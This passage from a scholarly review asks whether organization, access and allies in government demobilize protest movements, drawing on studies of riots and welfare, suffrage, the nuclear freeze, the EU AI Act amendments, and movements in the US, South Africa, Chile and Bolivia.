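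Morris Zelditch pointed out in a 1978 review that the groups were not independent. One group's victory can make the next group's easier, as when a union's success at one company persuades other employers to settle. The fifty-three groups therefore provide less information than the same number of independent cases would. Other critics objected that Gamson did not separate objective success from people's perceptions of it.

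The worst limitation of Gamson's study for the argument about co-optation is that he treated a challenge as over, and stopped observing it, once the group had dissolved, become inactive or won acceptance. The data can therefore show which tactics preceded acceptance, but not whether a group protested less afterwards, as critics of access predict. A European research team later designed a study better suited to this question, which would follow over time the conflicts of 180 protest groups in six countries from 1960 to 1980.

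Studies of other movements have also reached different conclusions because they measured success differently. Kolb compares two studies of the civil rights movement's effect on laws against job discrimination. Paul Burstein counted the sponsors of bills in Congress and found that protest had no influence, while Wayne Santoro measured how comprehensive the bills were and found a strong influence. Both could be right if protest persuaded existing supporters to write stronger bills without winning over new ones. Kolb is also skeptical of a study that used the annual budget of the Commission on Civil Rights to measure the whole movement's policy success, since a weak result might only mean that the budget was a poor measure.

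### Did riots raise the welfare rolls?

The riots of the 1960s had very little organization, while Gamson's groups all had some, so the riots offer a better test of whether disruption can win concessions by itself. In *Regulating the Poor* (1971), Piven and Cloward argued that governments expand relief when mass unemployment leads to disorder, then cut it back when calm returns, which pushes people into low-wage work. They attributed the expansion of the 1960s to riots, federal antipoverty programs, and white politicians' response to a growing black electorate. All three grew in the same decade and often in the same places, so a statistical test has to separate their effects.

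The early results varied with what researchers measured. William Berkowitz (1974) found that neighborhoods that had rioted improved no more between 1960 and 1970 than those that had not. William Kelly and David Snyder (1980) found that neither the frequency nor the severity of violence affected black residents' incomes or jobs in American cities. Susan Welch (1975) looked at city budgets and found that riots raised spending on control and punishment much more than spending that helped the rioters. But David Colby (1975), comparing states, found that riots increased both the number of people on AFDC and the payments they received, and Edward Jennings (1979) found some support for the effect on the number of recipients.

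These findings can be compatible, because officials can approve more welfare applications in a few weeks but cannot quickly raise wages or rebuild a neighborhood. Riots may therefore have won relief without changing the conditions that made people need it. This would partly support Piven and Cloward's theory, which predicts this kind of concession.

Robert Albritton disputed even the link with welfare in 1979. He attributed the growth in the rolls to changes in federal law that gave states a reason to expand their programs. Congress passed that law in July 1965, before most of the large riots, so the riots can hardly have caused it. Fuller reports that a 1982 study by Colby found more welfare recipients in the parts of Mississippi where there had been more nonviolent protest between 1960 and 1970. Scholars sometimes list Colby's study as another negative result, but it is at most evidence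 against an effect of rioting.

### Why comparing places can hide an effect

A comparison between riotous and calm places assumes that officials respond only where the riots happened. Suppose instead that riots in ten states frighten Congress into loosening the welfare rules for everyone. These invented figures show what a researcher comparing states would find:

| What happens after the riots | Growth in ten riot states | Growth in forty calm states | Effect found by comparing states |
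|---|---|---|---|
| Congress loosens the rules everywhere | 50% | 50% | None |
| Riot states also apply the new rules more generously | 70% | 50% | 20 points |

In the first case, the riots caused all of the growth, but the comparison shows no effect. In the second, it shows only the extra 20 points. Following the whole country over time would capture the national response, but there are only a few years to compare. It would also be hard to separate the effect of the riots from the effects of other changes in the late 1960s, including new lawyers for the poor, new court rulings and the welfare rights campaign.

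Larry Isaac and William Kelly (1981) examined both national and local figures and found a clearer connection between riots and welfare in the national ones. Sanford Schram and Patrick Turbett (1983) proposed a two-step process in which riots first led the federal government to liberalize welfare policy, and the states that had experienced more rioting then did more to implement it. Alexander Hicks and Duane Swank (1983) also found support for Piven and Cloward's argument when they examined efforts to enroll poor people in welfare alongside disorder.

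The later studies make a good case that disorder contributed to the growth of welfare, but they do not show that it was the main cause, since applications were already rising before the riots. More generally, a movement that wins a national reform will look ineffective if researchers compare towns where it marched with towns where it did not, because the reform applies to both.

### Votes and punishment

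In a 1997 article on the American states, Richard Fording examined when officials respond to disorder with benefits and when they respond with force. He argued that the effect of violence depends on whether protesters and their neighbors can vote, because politicians have a reason to win back voters but risk little by repressing people who cannot vote. He found that black insurgency did more to expand welfare in states where black residents had access to the ballot.

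Piven and Cloward also thought that disruption works through elections, so Fording's result supports their theory. But it contradicts the strong form of the claim about access, since here the vote made disruption more effective.

Fording's 2001 article added imprisonment to the comparison. If welfare grew because black citizens had gained political influence, as a pluralist would expect, the gains should have lasted after the riots ended. If officials were mainly trying to restore order, they should have used punishment as well as relief and become less generous once order returned. Fording found more support for the second account. States responded with both relief and punishment, and policy later became more punitive. Welch's earlier study of city budgets had suggested the same. A study that counted only welfare recipients would have missed the harm to people who went to prison.

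Other researchers have studied why force succeeds in some conflicts and fails in others. Paul Schumaker (1978) found that tactics such as strikes and disruption usually help when the conflict stays between protesters and their target, and usually hurt when the wider public becomes involved. In the most comprehensive early study of the riots, James Button (1978) concluded that violence can bring change when officials have resources to spare, the violence is serious but not overwhelming, much of the public sympathizes, and the demands are clear and limited. His last condition was that people also press those demands through conventional channels, which means lobbyists and lawyers help disruption succeed.

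### Larger data sets since 2020

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) measured how voters reacted to black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests gave Democratic presidential candidates 1.6 to 2.5 percent more of the vote. Violent protests had the opposite effect. Because violent protests are more likely in dry weather, Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after Martin Luther King's assassination, to separate the effect of violence from the effects of other differences between places. He estimated that violence moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percent, probably enough to elect Richard Nixon.

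Together with the welfare studies, this finding suggests that the same riots could win short-term concessions from officials and soon afterwards help elect less sympathetic ones. It also suggests that nonviolent disruption works better than either rioting or quiet lobbying. However, the lower and upper estimates are far apart, and they concern votes rather than policy.

Erica Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) covers 628 campaigns since 1900 that tried to overthrow a government or win territorial independence. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones. After 2010 the rates fell to less than 34 percent and 8 percent. Chenoweth attributes the decline partly to smaller campaigns that rely on street demonstrations instead of strikes and other forms of noncooperation, and partly to digital organizing that draws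 crowds quickly but leaves them without leaders who can plan or negotiate. This gives some support to both Piven's argument about withheld cooperation and the case for organization. All these campaigns sought to displace a government or its rule, and Gamson's groups with that type of goal usually failed, so findings about one kind of challenge may not carry over to the other.

Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023) asked scholars of protest for their own judgments. They ranked the strategic use of nonviolent disruption as the most important tactical factor in a movement's success. Among organizational factors, they ranked the ability to mobilize and grow quickly after outside events first and decentralized decision-making last. Sixty-nine percent thought disruption was effective for causes with high public awareness and support, but only 30 percent thought so for well-known causes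 with little support. Many respondents presumably formed these opinions by reading the studies described here.

### Whether organization reduces disruption

The demobilization argument holds that organization or access reduces a movement's disruption, and that the loss of disruption then reduces what the movement wins. Nearly all of the statistical work concerns the second step. The riot studies measure disorder and welfare but seldom the organizations involved, and Gamson's observations stop when a group gains acceptance.

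Research on strikes comes closer, because strike records often show whether a union was involved and how long the strike lasted. Carol Conell (1978) found that union sponsorship made strikes in late nineteenth-century Massachusetts last longer and succeed more often. Organization sustained disruption there, probably by helping workers get by without wages. Edward Shorter and Charles Tilly found that high unionization in France tended to lead to compromise. Critics of unions could call that evidence of moderation, but whether workers lost by compromising depends on how many strikes they would otherwise have won and how many they would have lost.

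A study by Daniel Cress and David Snow (2000) shows that whether homeless people's organizations needed disruption to succeed depended on their access to city government. As Fuller summarizes it, some groups succeeded by disrupting while they had allies on the city council. Others succeeded without disruption in cities that already had an agency for homelessness. Where a group had both the allies and the agency, its tactics made no difference.

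Researchers could test directly whether institutionalization demobilizes movements by recording each group's staff, official seats and disruptive actions every year, starting before it gained access. They could then compare groups that gained seats with similar groups still waiting for them, as long as they also counted protests by splinter groups.

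## Legislative records of what happens after a law passes

Gamson's observations stop when a challenger succeeds. Legislative records can show what happens next, because they continue to document votes, budgets, amendments and deadlines long after protests end. They seldom show how many people would still turn out to protest, so they are better evidence of which gains movements keep than of whether movements demobilize.

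### Why pressure fades after a win

The reassurance that Edelman described is one reason pressure fades after a law passes. Reporters also turn to unresolved issues, and donors may stop giving, as they eventually did after victories in the campaign against the death penalty. Meanwhile, the work moves to agencies that spend years writing detailed rules, a process few volunteers follow.

Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), expect the problem to be worst when a reform takes something from a well-organized group to give everyone else a small benefit. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to prevent another financial crash, left regulators to fill in much of its content. In the first three months of 2011, 488 companies, trade associations and other groups reported lobbying on it. By September 2013, regulators had missed 61 percent of the 280 rule-writing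 deadlines that had passed. Lobbying contributed to the delays, but agencies also fought over jurisdiction, and Republicans in Congress refused to increase the agencies' budgets much.

Outright repeal is uncommon. Patashnik and Zelizer cite an estimate by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell that a US spending program has a 1 percent risk of termination in each year of its first decade. At that rate, about 90 percent of programs would last ten years, and the yearly survival chance of 0.99 is well above the break-even point of about 0.89 in the earlier worked example. But a program can survive on a fraction of its budget, and many of the programs counted presumably never had determined opponents.

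### The women's vote and the Sheppard-Towner Act

The Nineteenth Amendment gave American women the vote nationwide in August 1920, although southern states kept most black women from using it. Women's organizations then made their first goal a bill to fund health education for mothers and infants. Government studies had found that 80 percent of expectant mothers received no advice or trained care. According to *The Sheppard-Towner Act* (Lemons, 1969), the bill had made little progress since 1918. In 1921 it passed the Senate 63 to 7 and the House 279 to 39.

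Lemons attributes much of this to fear, since nobody knew how women would vote. A joint committee of women's organizations claimed to speak for 20 million members, and its lobbyists interviewed fifty congressmen a day. A House committee chairman who had opposed suffrage refused for months to hold hearings. Prominent Republican women warned President Warren Harding that the delay was alienating women, and he pressed the chairman to act. Senator William Kenyon, who supported the bill, thought his colleagues would have killed it in a secret vote.

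The law authorized about $1.2 million a year, mostly as matching grants to states, and only until June 1927. The American Medical Association fought it throughout, regarding it as a step toward state medicine. A small group of senators held up its renewal until supporters accepted a two-year extension that also repealed the law effective June 30, 1929. Poor results do not explain the repeal, since *Saving Babies*, a study of the program, estimates that its activities account for 9 to 21 percent of the fall in infant mortality over the period.

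Harvey (1998), in *Votes without leverage*, argues that politicians stopped being afraid because the parties reached women voters before women's organizations did. Before 1920, the leaders of these organizations had good reason to build them to win the vote, and afterwards they needed time to adapt them to elections. In the meantime, the parties recruited women directly. A legislator who wanted women's votes could then get them through his party and had little need to please the League of Women Voters, the successor to the main suffrage organization. By the end of the 1920s, according to *The Political Consequences of Suffrage Exclusion* (1996), female political leaders were complaining that women's lobbying groups were ineffective and did nothing to mobilize voters.

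A rival explanation is that women never formed a voting bloc that could be captured. On this view, politicians overestimated the threat in 1921 and corrected themselves after seeing that women's votes split much as men's did. Most scholars doubt that a united bloc ever formed, but *The Electoral Impact of Newly Enfranchised Groups* offers evidence that women voters did punish some politicians. It compares how support for incumbents changed after suffrage in counties with more women and counties with fewer. Conservative incumbents lost votes where state suffrage organizations had been strongest, while other incumbents were unaffected.

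If this is right, the threat was real where a movement had organized it, which fits neither explanation in its simplest form. However, the study divides strong movements from weak ones at the first cutoff that produced substantial and significant results, which makes a chance finding more likely. The losses lasted "until at least the second election," in 1922, well before the fight over renewal.

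Suffrage had a similarly brief effect on the states. Moehling and Thomasson (2012), in *The Political Economy of Saving Mothers and Babies*, found that the timing of women's suffrage influenced states' participation in the program but not their public health spending after it ended. The states that continued the work generally had sizable health budgets before the program began.

Like Fording's findings on riots and welfare, the case counts against the strong form of the claim, because the vote gave the lobbyists their leverage. It also fits Acemoglu and Robinson's distinction between kinds of gain, since Congress ended the program but women kept the vote. The loss was also temporary, as the Social Security Act of 1935 restored federal money for maternal and child health. *Federal Aid to Women and Children* credits women reformers' decades of institution building with laying the groundwork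 for parts of the later welfare state.

### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s drew much larger crowds but never obtained a binding law. It demanded that the United States and the Soviet Union agree to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On June 12, 1982, a crowd usually estimated at up to a million people rallied for disarmament in New York, the largest political demonstration in US history at that time. Voters in eight states endorsed a freeze that November. According to Meyer and Rochon in *Coalitions and Political Movements*, the campaign also organized a mass lobby in Washington and worked in elections.

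The House of Representatives narrowly rejected a freeze resolution in August 1982. In May 1983 it passed one by 278 votes to 149, but only after adding an amendment that would end the freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set period. Later that month it voted to fund the MX, a new long-range missile. The Senate never passed the resolution. The House vote was an almost purely symbolic concession, since it let members record their concern without stopping any weapons.

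*Institutionalizing Dissent* (Meyer 1993) makes an earlier version of Meyer and Laschever's argument about easy access, using the nuclear freeze movement as its case, and traces that access to the division of power among many bodies. Meyer's later essay *How to Save the World* describes how the process works for nuclear weapons. Experts who are losing an argument inside government turn to the public for help, and a movement grows around a demand simple enough to fit on a placard. Officials then soften their language and return to arms talks, which makes the demand seem less urgent and a broad coalition harder to hold together.

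Meyer rejects the idea that antinuclear movements decline simply because people get tired. The timing supports this view for the nuclear freeze movement, which shrank as President Ronald Reagan moderated his rhetoric, even though military spending kept rising and NATO placed new missiles in Europe. But supporters could have tired at the same time, and it isn't possible to separate the two causes by studying one movement. The freeze also had little disruptive power to lose, since neither marchers nor referendum voters were withholding anything the government needed.

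Meyer also makes the best case for the freeze's influence, arguing that the movement pressed the Reagan administration to restore arms control, which gave the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev the leverage to continue reforms that helped end the Cold War. The American and Soviet arsenals later shrank substantially. If Meyer is right, the official response that dissolved the movement also achieved part of what the movement wanted.

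The first step in this argument is more convincing than the rest. Reagan's declaration that nuclear war was unwinnable came soon after the protests, but Gorbachev had his own reasons for reform, including a failing economy. Meyer notes that officials rarely admit to yielding to protesters, so he infers influence from policy changes that are hard to explain otherwise. He proposes looking for these changes in doctrine, weapons programs, spending, arms control, rhetoric and popular culture. With so many places to look, a researcher is likely to find some change in the right direction whether or not protest caused it. Meyer also illustrates how a partial win can mislead supporters. After the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the number of tests rose because governments moved them underground.

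### Laws that create their own defenders

Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* follows reforms made on behalf of the general public, often against powerful interests. In a review of the book, *How to sustain reforms*, Kelman (2008) says its main conclusion is that such reforms last best when they change institutions or the way policy gets made.

When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also abolished the board that had protected them from competition. Airlines reorganized to survive, and those that could not do so merged or failed, so hardly anyone was left who could return to the old system. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, by contrast, closed many loopholes but did not change the procedures through which Congress grants them, so lobbyists went back to the same committees and the loopholes returned.

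A law can also last because it creates beneficiaries who will defend it. Social Security began collecting taxes in 1937 but was not due to pay regular pensions until 1942, and its supporters worried that it would not survive. Congress moved the first payments up to 1940 and made them more generous, and retired people eventually became the most politically active age group in the country. By contrast, the Model Cities program of the 1960s was meant to concentrate money on a dozen distressed cities. Congress made 227 districts eligible without adding funds, so no recipient got enough money to have a strong reason to defend the program.

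Sheppard-Towner had few such defenses. Its grants were small, mothers needed its services for only a short part of their lives, and the doctors who opposed it had a permanent association. Patashnik's theory would have predicted trouble, although these weaknesses are easier to find in a law known to have failed. Having beneficiaries does not always protect a law. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the health program for the elderly, then repealed the expansion about a year later after opponents falsely claimed that every recipient would have to pay the highest premium.

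When a law's beneficiaries are scattered and its opponents are organized, the theory predicts erosion more often than repeal. The law stays on the books, but opponents win delays, exemptions and small enforcement budgets. Patashnik and Zelizer acknowledge the Clean Air Act as an exception. This may be partly because environmental groups have permanent legal staff. If so, professionalization helped protect the gains of protest.

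### The EU AI Act after adoption

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, is a recent law of this type. It bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It also regulates general-purpose models, including frontier developers' models. Its benefits are spread across everyone a faulty system might harm, while its costs fall on companies that know what they will have to pay.

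In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the Act through a "digital omnibus," a package of changes to several digital laws. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European firms, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had called for a two-year pause. More than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions, including the network European Digital Rights, opposed the omnibus as a rollback of hard-won protections.

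Parliament approved the AI amendments on June 16, 2026, and the Council, which represents the member governments, gave its final approval on June 29, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The main changes in timing were these:

| Duty | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
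| High-risk uses such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| National test environments for developers | August 2026 | August 2027 |

The omnibus also simplified obligations for smaller organizations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. But it also strengthened the law with new bans, effective December 2, 2026, on AI tools that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. As of early December 2026, the original bans and the rules for general-purpose models are in force, but the first high-risk rules do not apply to companies for another year.

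Observers disagree about how much the amendments matter. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) describes them as support for companies that keeps the law's main provisions. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says Brussels has only gained time.

Much of this fits Patashnik's theory. The law survived, duties that were costly to organized companies were delayed, and protection grew where the victims were easy to picture. But a lack of technical standards could also explain the delay. Companies can show that they comply with the high-risk rules by following official standards, and the bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one standard had been published by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated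 that month. Lobbying and missing standards would both have delayed the high-risk rules, so we cannot tell from the new dates which mattered more. The two causes may also overlap, since company experts help write such standards.

The case is even weaker evidence about demobilization. The Act began as a Commission proposal in 2021, without a mass movement behind it that could have demobilized. There is also no similar law with stronger defenders to compare it with, and most of the high-risk duties have never applied, so nobody knows how strictly regulators will enforce them. December 2027 will be a better test. If the standards are ready by then and the EU still postpones the rules, missing standards will no longer explain the delay.

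## Protest surveys and country cases of movements whose allies take office

Researchers can survey demonstrators in the street to learn who keeps protesting, which legislative records seldom show. These surveys are especially useful when a movement's allies win an election, because turnout may then fall before any policy has changed.

An ally's victory could demobilize a movement in four ways. Skilled leaders may leave for government jobs, as AI safety researchers do when they join government institutes. Supporters may trust their allies to act without pressure, or they may keep quiet for fear of helping the opposition. Organizations may come to depend on state funding.

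### Surveys at American antiwar protests

The movement against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan drew enormous crowds under President George W. Bush. From 2004 to 2010, the social scientists Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas took teams to most of its largest national protests and surveyed more than 10,000 people, according to *How Partisanship Killed the Anti-War Movement*, Reason's review of their book *Party in the Street*. Their 2011 article *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* uses 5,398 surveys from 2007 to 2009.

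The surveyors spread out along one edge of the crowd and walked toward the other side. Each picked someone as a starting point, counted past that person and approached the fifth, which made it harder to choose people because they looked friendly. About 80 percent of those they approached took part, a high rate for such research. Walgrave and Verhulst (2011), in *Selection and response bias*, list two British marches where researchers who relied partly on mailed questionnaires got response rates of 28 and 36 percent.

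On January 27, 2007, over 100,000 people marched in Washington to demand that the new Democratic Congress end the war in Iraq. By October 2009, a year after Barack Obama's election, protests were drawing only hundreds. Over the same three years, the share of protesters who called themselves Democrats fell from about 50 percent to about 20 percent, according to a Wall Street Journal summary quoted by Econlib (2011).

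Obama kept to the timetable for leaving Iraq that Bush's team had negotiated and greatly expanded the war in Afghanistan. More than 1,500 American troops died there in his first term, nearly three times as many as in Bush's eight years. Heaney and Rojas therefore conclude that the antiwar movement demobilized "not in response to a policy victory, but in response to a party victory." They argue that hostility to Republicans had led many Democrats to protest, and that once Obama was president, these Democrats trusted him to deal with the wars and turned to other causes, such as health care.

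The surveys support this. Democrats with strong anti-Republican attitudes were more likely to attend rallies, and Democrats were more likely than other protesters to think Obama was managing the wars well. *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011), a University of Michigan press release, also reports that the Democratic share of protesters fell from 37 percent in January 2009 to 19 percent that November, while the third-party share rose from 16 to 34 percent. The longer decline across many protests is better evidence, because the January figure comes from protests at Obama's inauguration and the November figure comes from a single rally by the Black Is Back Coalition, which probably never attracted many mainstream Democrats.

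Some rough arithmetic shows how much the departure of Democrats can explain. The table takes 500 as a stand-in for "hundreds."

| | January 2007 | Late 2009 | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 50,000 | 100 | 99.8% |
| Everyone else | 50,000 | 400 | 99.2% |
| Total | 100,000 | 500 | 99.5% |

Democrats left faster, but nearly everyone else left too. If only Democrats had left, about 50,000 people would still have been marching. Heaney and Rojas explain this by arguing that the loss of Democrats broke up the movement's broadest coalition, and without it nobody could organize a mass rally. The leading coalition, United for Peace and Justice, once had paid staff and a budget of more than $1 million. By 2010 it was run by volunteers on less than $100,000.

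### Recession, withdrawal and fatigue

The financial crisis could also have left the coalition without money. Heaney and Rojas (2015), in *Social Movements in a Polarized America*, accept that scarce funding and burnout contributed to the decline. But protests were already shrinking in 2007, before the recession began, and the conservative Tea Party movement drew large crowds during the recession, though with help from wealthy donors.

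Troop withdrawals cannot explain the start of the decline either, since Bush was sending more troops to Iraq in 2007. They better explain what happened later. In the reader comments on Econlib (2015), former protester Daniel Kuehn objected that he had opposed the invasion of Iraq but not the war in Afghanistan, so he had no reason to march once troops were leaving Iraq. If many Democrats agreed with him while third-party radicals opposed both wars, Democrats would have left first even without any party loyalty. To rule this out, a researcher would need to know which war each marcher was protesting.

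Fatigue should shrink every group of protesters, so Heaney and Rojas treat the faster departure of Democrats as evidence of another cause. However, people with weaker commitments probably tire sooner, and Democrats may have been less committed to the antiwar cause than the radicals they marched with. Partisanship is a better explanation for why Democrats left first than for why almost everyone left.

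Activists also dispute whether leaders or followers gave up. Heaney and Rojas found that the main organizations tried harder to mobilize people in 2007 and 2008 while turnout fell, which suggests that individuals were losing interest. They think leaders' decisions mattered more in 2009 and 2010. David Swanson, an antiwar organizer writing in ZNetwork's *It's the Blind Partisanship*, argues that organizations were already at fault before then. He recalls that in March 2007 the liberal group MoveOn polled its members on the Democratic leadership's bill to fund the war with restrictions, but left out a rival plan to fund only a withdrawal. In 2009, the comment he heard most often on organizers' conference calls was that it was "too early to be seen as protesting Obama."

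Surveys taken at protests cannot show why Democrats stayed away, because they reach only the people who attended. The absent Democrats may have trusted Obama, run out of money or grown tired. The Democratic share of the crowd could also fall without anyone leaving, if disillusioned Democrats kept marching but began calling themselves independents.

Heaney and Rojas think that working with the Democrats, whose supporters had helped the antiwar movement grow, was probably still the movement's best strategy. They also think Occupy Wall Street narrowed its own support by keeping parties away. Good Authority's *What happened to the antiwar movement* adds that the Tea Party, the most successful of the three movements they compared, was also the closest to a party. But the Tea Party grew while its opponents held the White House, so its success does not show how such a movement fares once its own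 side is in power.

### South Africa's civic associations

Few antiwar organizers took government jobs under Obama, but much of the leadership of South Africa's civic movement moved into government. Civics were residents' associations in the black townships that had organized boycotts of rent and service charges against the apartheid state in the 1980s. In March 1992 they formed the South African National Civic Organisation (SANCO), an ally of the African National Congress (ANC), which won the first democratic election in April 1994.

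*SANCO* (Seekings 1997) traces the fifteen members of the organization's first national executive. Three went to the national parliament, four went to provincial legislatures, and two became senior provincial officials. More than half of SANCO's leaders then entered government through local elections, according to *Is Sanco a sleeping giant?* (Zuern 2004). SANCO had required leaders who entered government to resign their posts in the organization, but it dropped the rule because it could not do without them. If residents asked a councillor to lead a march on the local authority, one regional leader wondered, "Who will he lead the march against – himself?"

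By the mid-1990s, activity in most civics had reached a new low. In 1996 SANCO set out to recruit two million members within a year, but four months later it had 5,000. Zuern reports that residents still filled the meeting halls whenever the authorities threatened to cut off their electricity. Mayekiso, a civic leader, defended the civics in *The Civic Movement in South Africa* and cited their hotly contested internal elections as proof that they were active.

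Lost funding is a rival explanation for SANCO's decline. Foreign donors had funded the struggle against apartheid, and most of them stopped once the ANC was in power. SANCO's grants and donations fell from 1.6 million rand to 0.4 million between the 1995–96 and 1996–97 financial years. SANCO would have had to cut back even if all its leaders had stayed.

SANCO sat on many consultative bodies after 1994, but Seekings finds that it had "strikingly little influence" on housing policy, probably its main concern. It also backed a government campaign urging residents to pay the service charges they had once boycotted. In 2002 it withdrew at the last minute from a union strike against privatization. Its president explained that the strike was becoming a challenge to the ANC's leadership.

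Newer groups took up the confrontation that SANCO had abandoned. The Soweto Electricity Crisis Committee, for example, mobilized residents against disconnections. In May 2003 the state electricity company agreed to write off 1.39 billion rand of debts in Johannesburg. SANCO took part in the negotiations and took formal credit, but Zuern attributes the concession to pressure from radical groups outside the talks. In Tshwane, the area around Pretoria, no such group had organized large protests beforehand, and the council refused SANCO's request to write off debts.

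The contrast fits Selznick's view that outsiders get real influence when they can cause trouble. But it comes from only one pair of cities, and the creditors differed. A national company may have found it easier to forgive debts than a city council that needed the revenue.

### Chile's neighborhood movements

Chile's *pobladores*, the residents of poor urban neighborhoods, had been seizing land for housing since the first half of the twentieth century, and they joined the national protests against Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship from 1983 to 1986. In 1990 a center-left coalition took office. Most of the new ministers came from parties that had worked with the neighborhoods rather than from the neighborhoods themselves.

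Escoffier (2023), in *La desmovilización social de los márgenes urbanos*, compares two poor neighborhoods in Santiago, using 32 interviews from 2012 and 2014. Nuevo Amanecer had been a stronghold of the left before the 1973 coup and protested against the dictatorship, but it stopped challenging authorities in the early 1990s. Most of its community leaders left their organizations or joined the institutions they had once pressured. El Castillo, which the dictatorship had created by moving families from informal settlements to the edge of the city, had never mobilized. Its residents lived with poverty, isolation and drug violence, which can keep people from protesting even when no one offers them office or subsidies.

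Escoffier argues that state funding prolonged the lull in protest. Local leaders who relied on officials for project money learned which activities officials rewarded, and their organizations began delivering services instead of making demands. He treats this political training as sufficient for demobilization where neighborhoods are isolated and have few political allies. The interviews describe the process well, but two neighborhoods are too few to establish that it is sufficient, and the interviewees were recalling changes from two decades earlier.

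The decline may also have begun before the allies took office. Sperberg, in *El significado de la sociedad civil para los pobres urbanos en Chile*, cites scholars who think party activists paralyzed the movement after 1986 or 1987. He also summarizes Patricia Hipsher's explanation that protest had failed to bring down the regime, neighborhood groups had adapted to party politics during the transition, and people feared a return of the polarization that preceded the coup. Sperberg classifies 16 percent of the urban poor in the new democracy as mainly protesting and another 25 percent as combining protest with petitioning officials, so demobilization was far from complete.

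The new governments subsidized housing on a large scale, which met the movement's main demand for many families and gave them less reason to protest. Much of this housing separated poor people from the rest of the city. *De la desaparición a la reemergencia*, based on fieldwork between 2010 and 2014, describes how *pobladores* later mobilized again to challenge that segregation.

### Bolivia's movements in government

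Evo Morales, the leader of Bolivia's coca growers' unions, won the presidency in December 2005 with about 54 percent of the vote. His party, the Movement Toward Socialism (MAS), had grown out of peasant unions, and leaders of several movements joined his first cabinet.

The unions kept mobilizing. In October 2008 tens of thousands of their members marched to La Paz to make Congress call a referendum on a new constitution, which voters approved the following January. Morales needed such pressure because his opponents controlled the Senate and several wealthy eastern regions. Marching in support of a government does not prove independence from it, but the base could also oppose him. When he raised fuel prices by as much as 83 percent in December 2010, protests that included his supporters made him reverse the decision within a week.

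The relationship worsened in 2011, when the government planned a road through an indigenous territory and police violently broke up a march against it. Two national indigenous organizations left the alliance that supported Morales, and government supporters then backed rival leaders within both. In November 2019, after a disputed election, weeks of protest and a police mutiny, the army's commander urged Morales to resign. The head of the main labor federation had also asked him to consider resigning, and he stepped down.

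The unions could still stop traffic after gaining access to government, but that access also gave their leaders a reason to fight each other for control of it. In August 2020 the unions blockaded roads across the country after an interim government postponed new elections, and that October the MAS candidate, Luis Arce, won. Arce and Morales then fought over the party and divided its allied organizations between them. Morales's followers blockaded roads for more than three weeks in late 2024, this time against a MAS president. In August 2025 the party's presidential candidate received about 3 percent of the vote.

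### Telling the four mechanisms apart

South Africa's trade unions also sent many experienced people into parliament and local government, and Seekings reports that this weakened them. Yet their federation kept nearly two million members and more than 1,500 full-time officials, and it significantly influenced the new constitution and labor law. Unions could deduct dues from wages, whereas civic associations had to collect them door to door from people who were often unemployed. Losing leaders therefore seems to do the most damage to organizations without a steady income of their own. Bolivia's peasant and coca growers' unions also had members and resources that did not depend on the state.

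State funding matters most in Escoffier's account of Chile, but organizations can defer to allies without taking money from them. Funding explains little about the American antiwar movement, which did not depend on government grants, or about SANCO, whose national office was nearly bankrupt when it chose loyalty to the ANC.

Trust and fear are harder to separate, because both keep people at home while their allies govern. The American surveys provide direct evidence of trust, since Democrats rated Obama's handling of the wars more highly than others did. The evidence of fear is mainly remarks by leaders, such as SANCO's president and the organizers on Swanson's calls. If an ally breaks a promise, people who stayed home out of trust should return to the streets, while those who feared the opposition should stay away, especially before an election. Antiwar protest did not revive when Obama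 escalated the war in Afghanistan. This counts against simple trust, but it would also be expected if the marchers had only ever opposed the war in Iraq.

Researchers cannot isolate any of the four mechanisms in the South African and Chilean cases, because each country changed its whole political system at the same time. A hated regime fell, banned parties became legal and foreign donors lost interest, all within a few years of the allies' victory. Bolivia avoids that problem because it was already a democracy when Morales won, but its unions were much stronger than the neighborhood groups in the other two countries.

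## Records of AI forums and consultations

A movement whose allies win an election may gain ministers and budgets. Groups that want to restrain AI companies have usually received much less, such as a place on an expert committee or a chance to comment on a draft. But these processes leave membership lists, successive drafts and resignation letters, so researchers can often check what participants changed.

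### Arnstein's ladder

Critics of such processes take much of their vocabulary from Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, the federal program for distressed neighborhoods, and drew many of her examples from it. She ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power they give:

| Level | Rungs, from the bottom up | What residents can do |
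|---|---|---|
| Nonparticipation | Manipulation, therapy | Receive lessons or treatment from officials |
| Tokenism | Informing, consultation, placation | Hear, speak and, at the highest of these rungs, advise |
| Citizen power | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Negotiate, hold most of the votes or run the program |

On the middle rungs, people can speak but don't make the decisions. In Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents spent an hour discussing where to put six small playgrounds. The neighborhood was half black and half white, but the city proposed four playgrounds for the white district. When black representatives objected, an official gave a long technical answer about land and costs, and the residents endorsed the plan. Placation, one of these rungs, typically means appointing a few handpicked poor people to a board on which others hold the majority, much like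 Selznick's formal co-optation.

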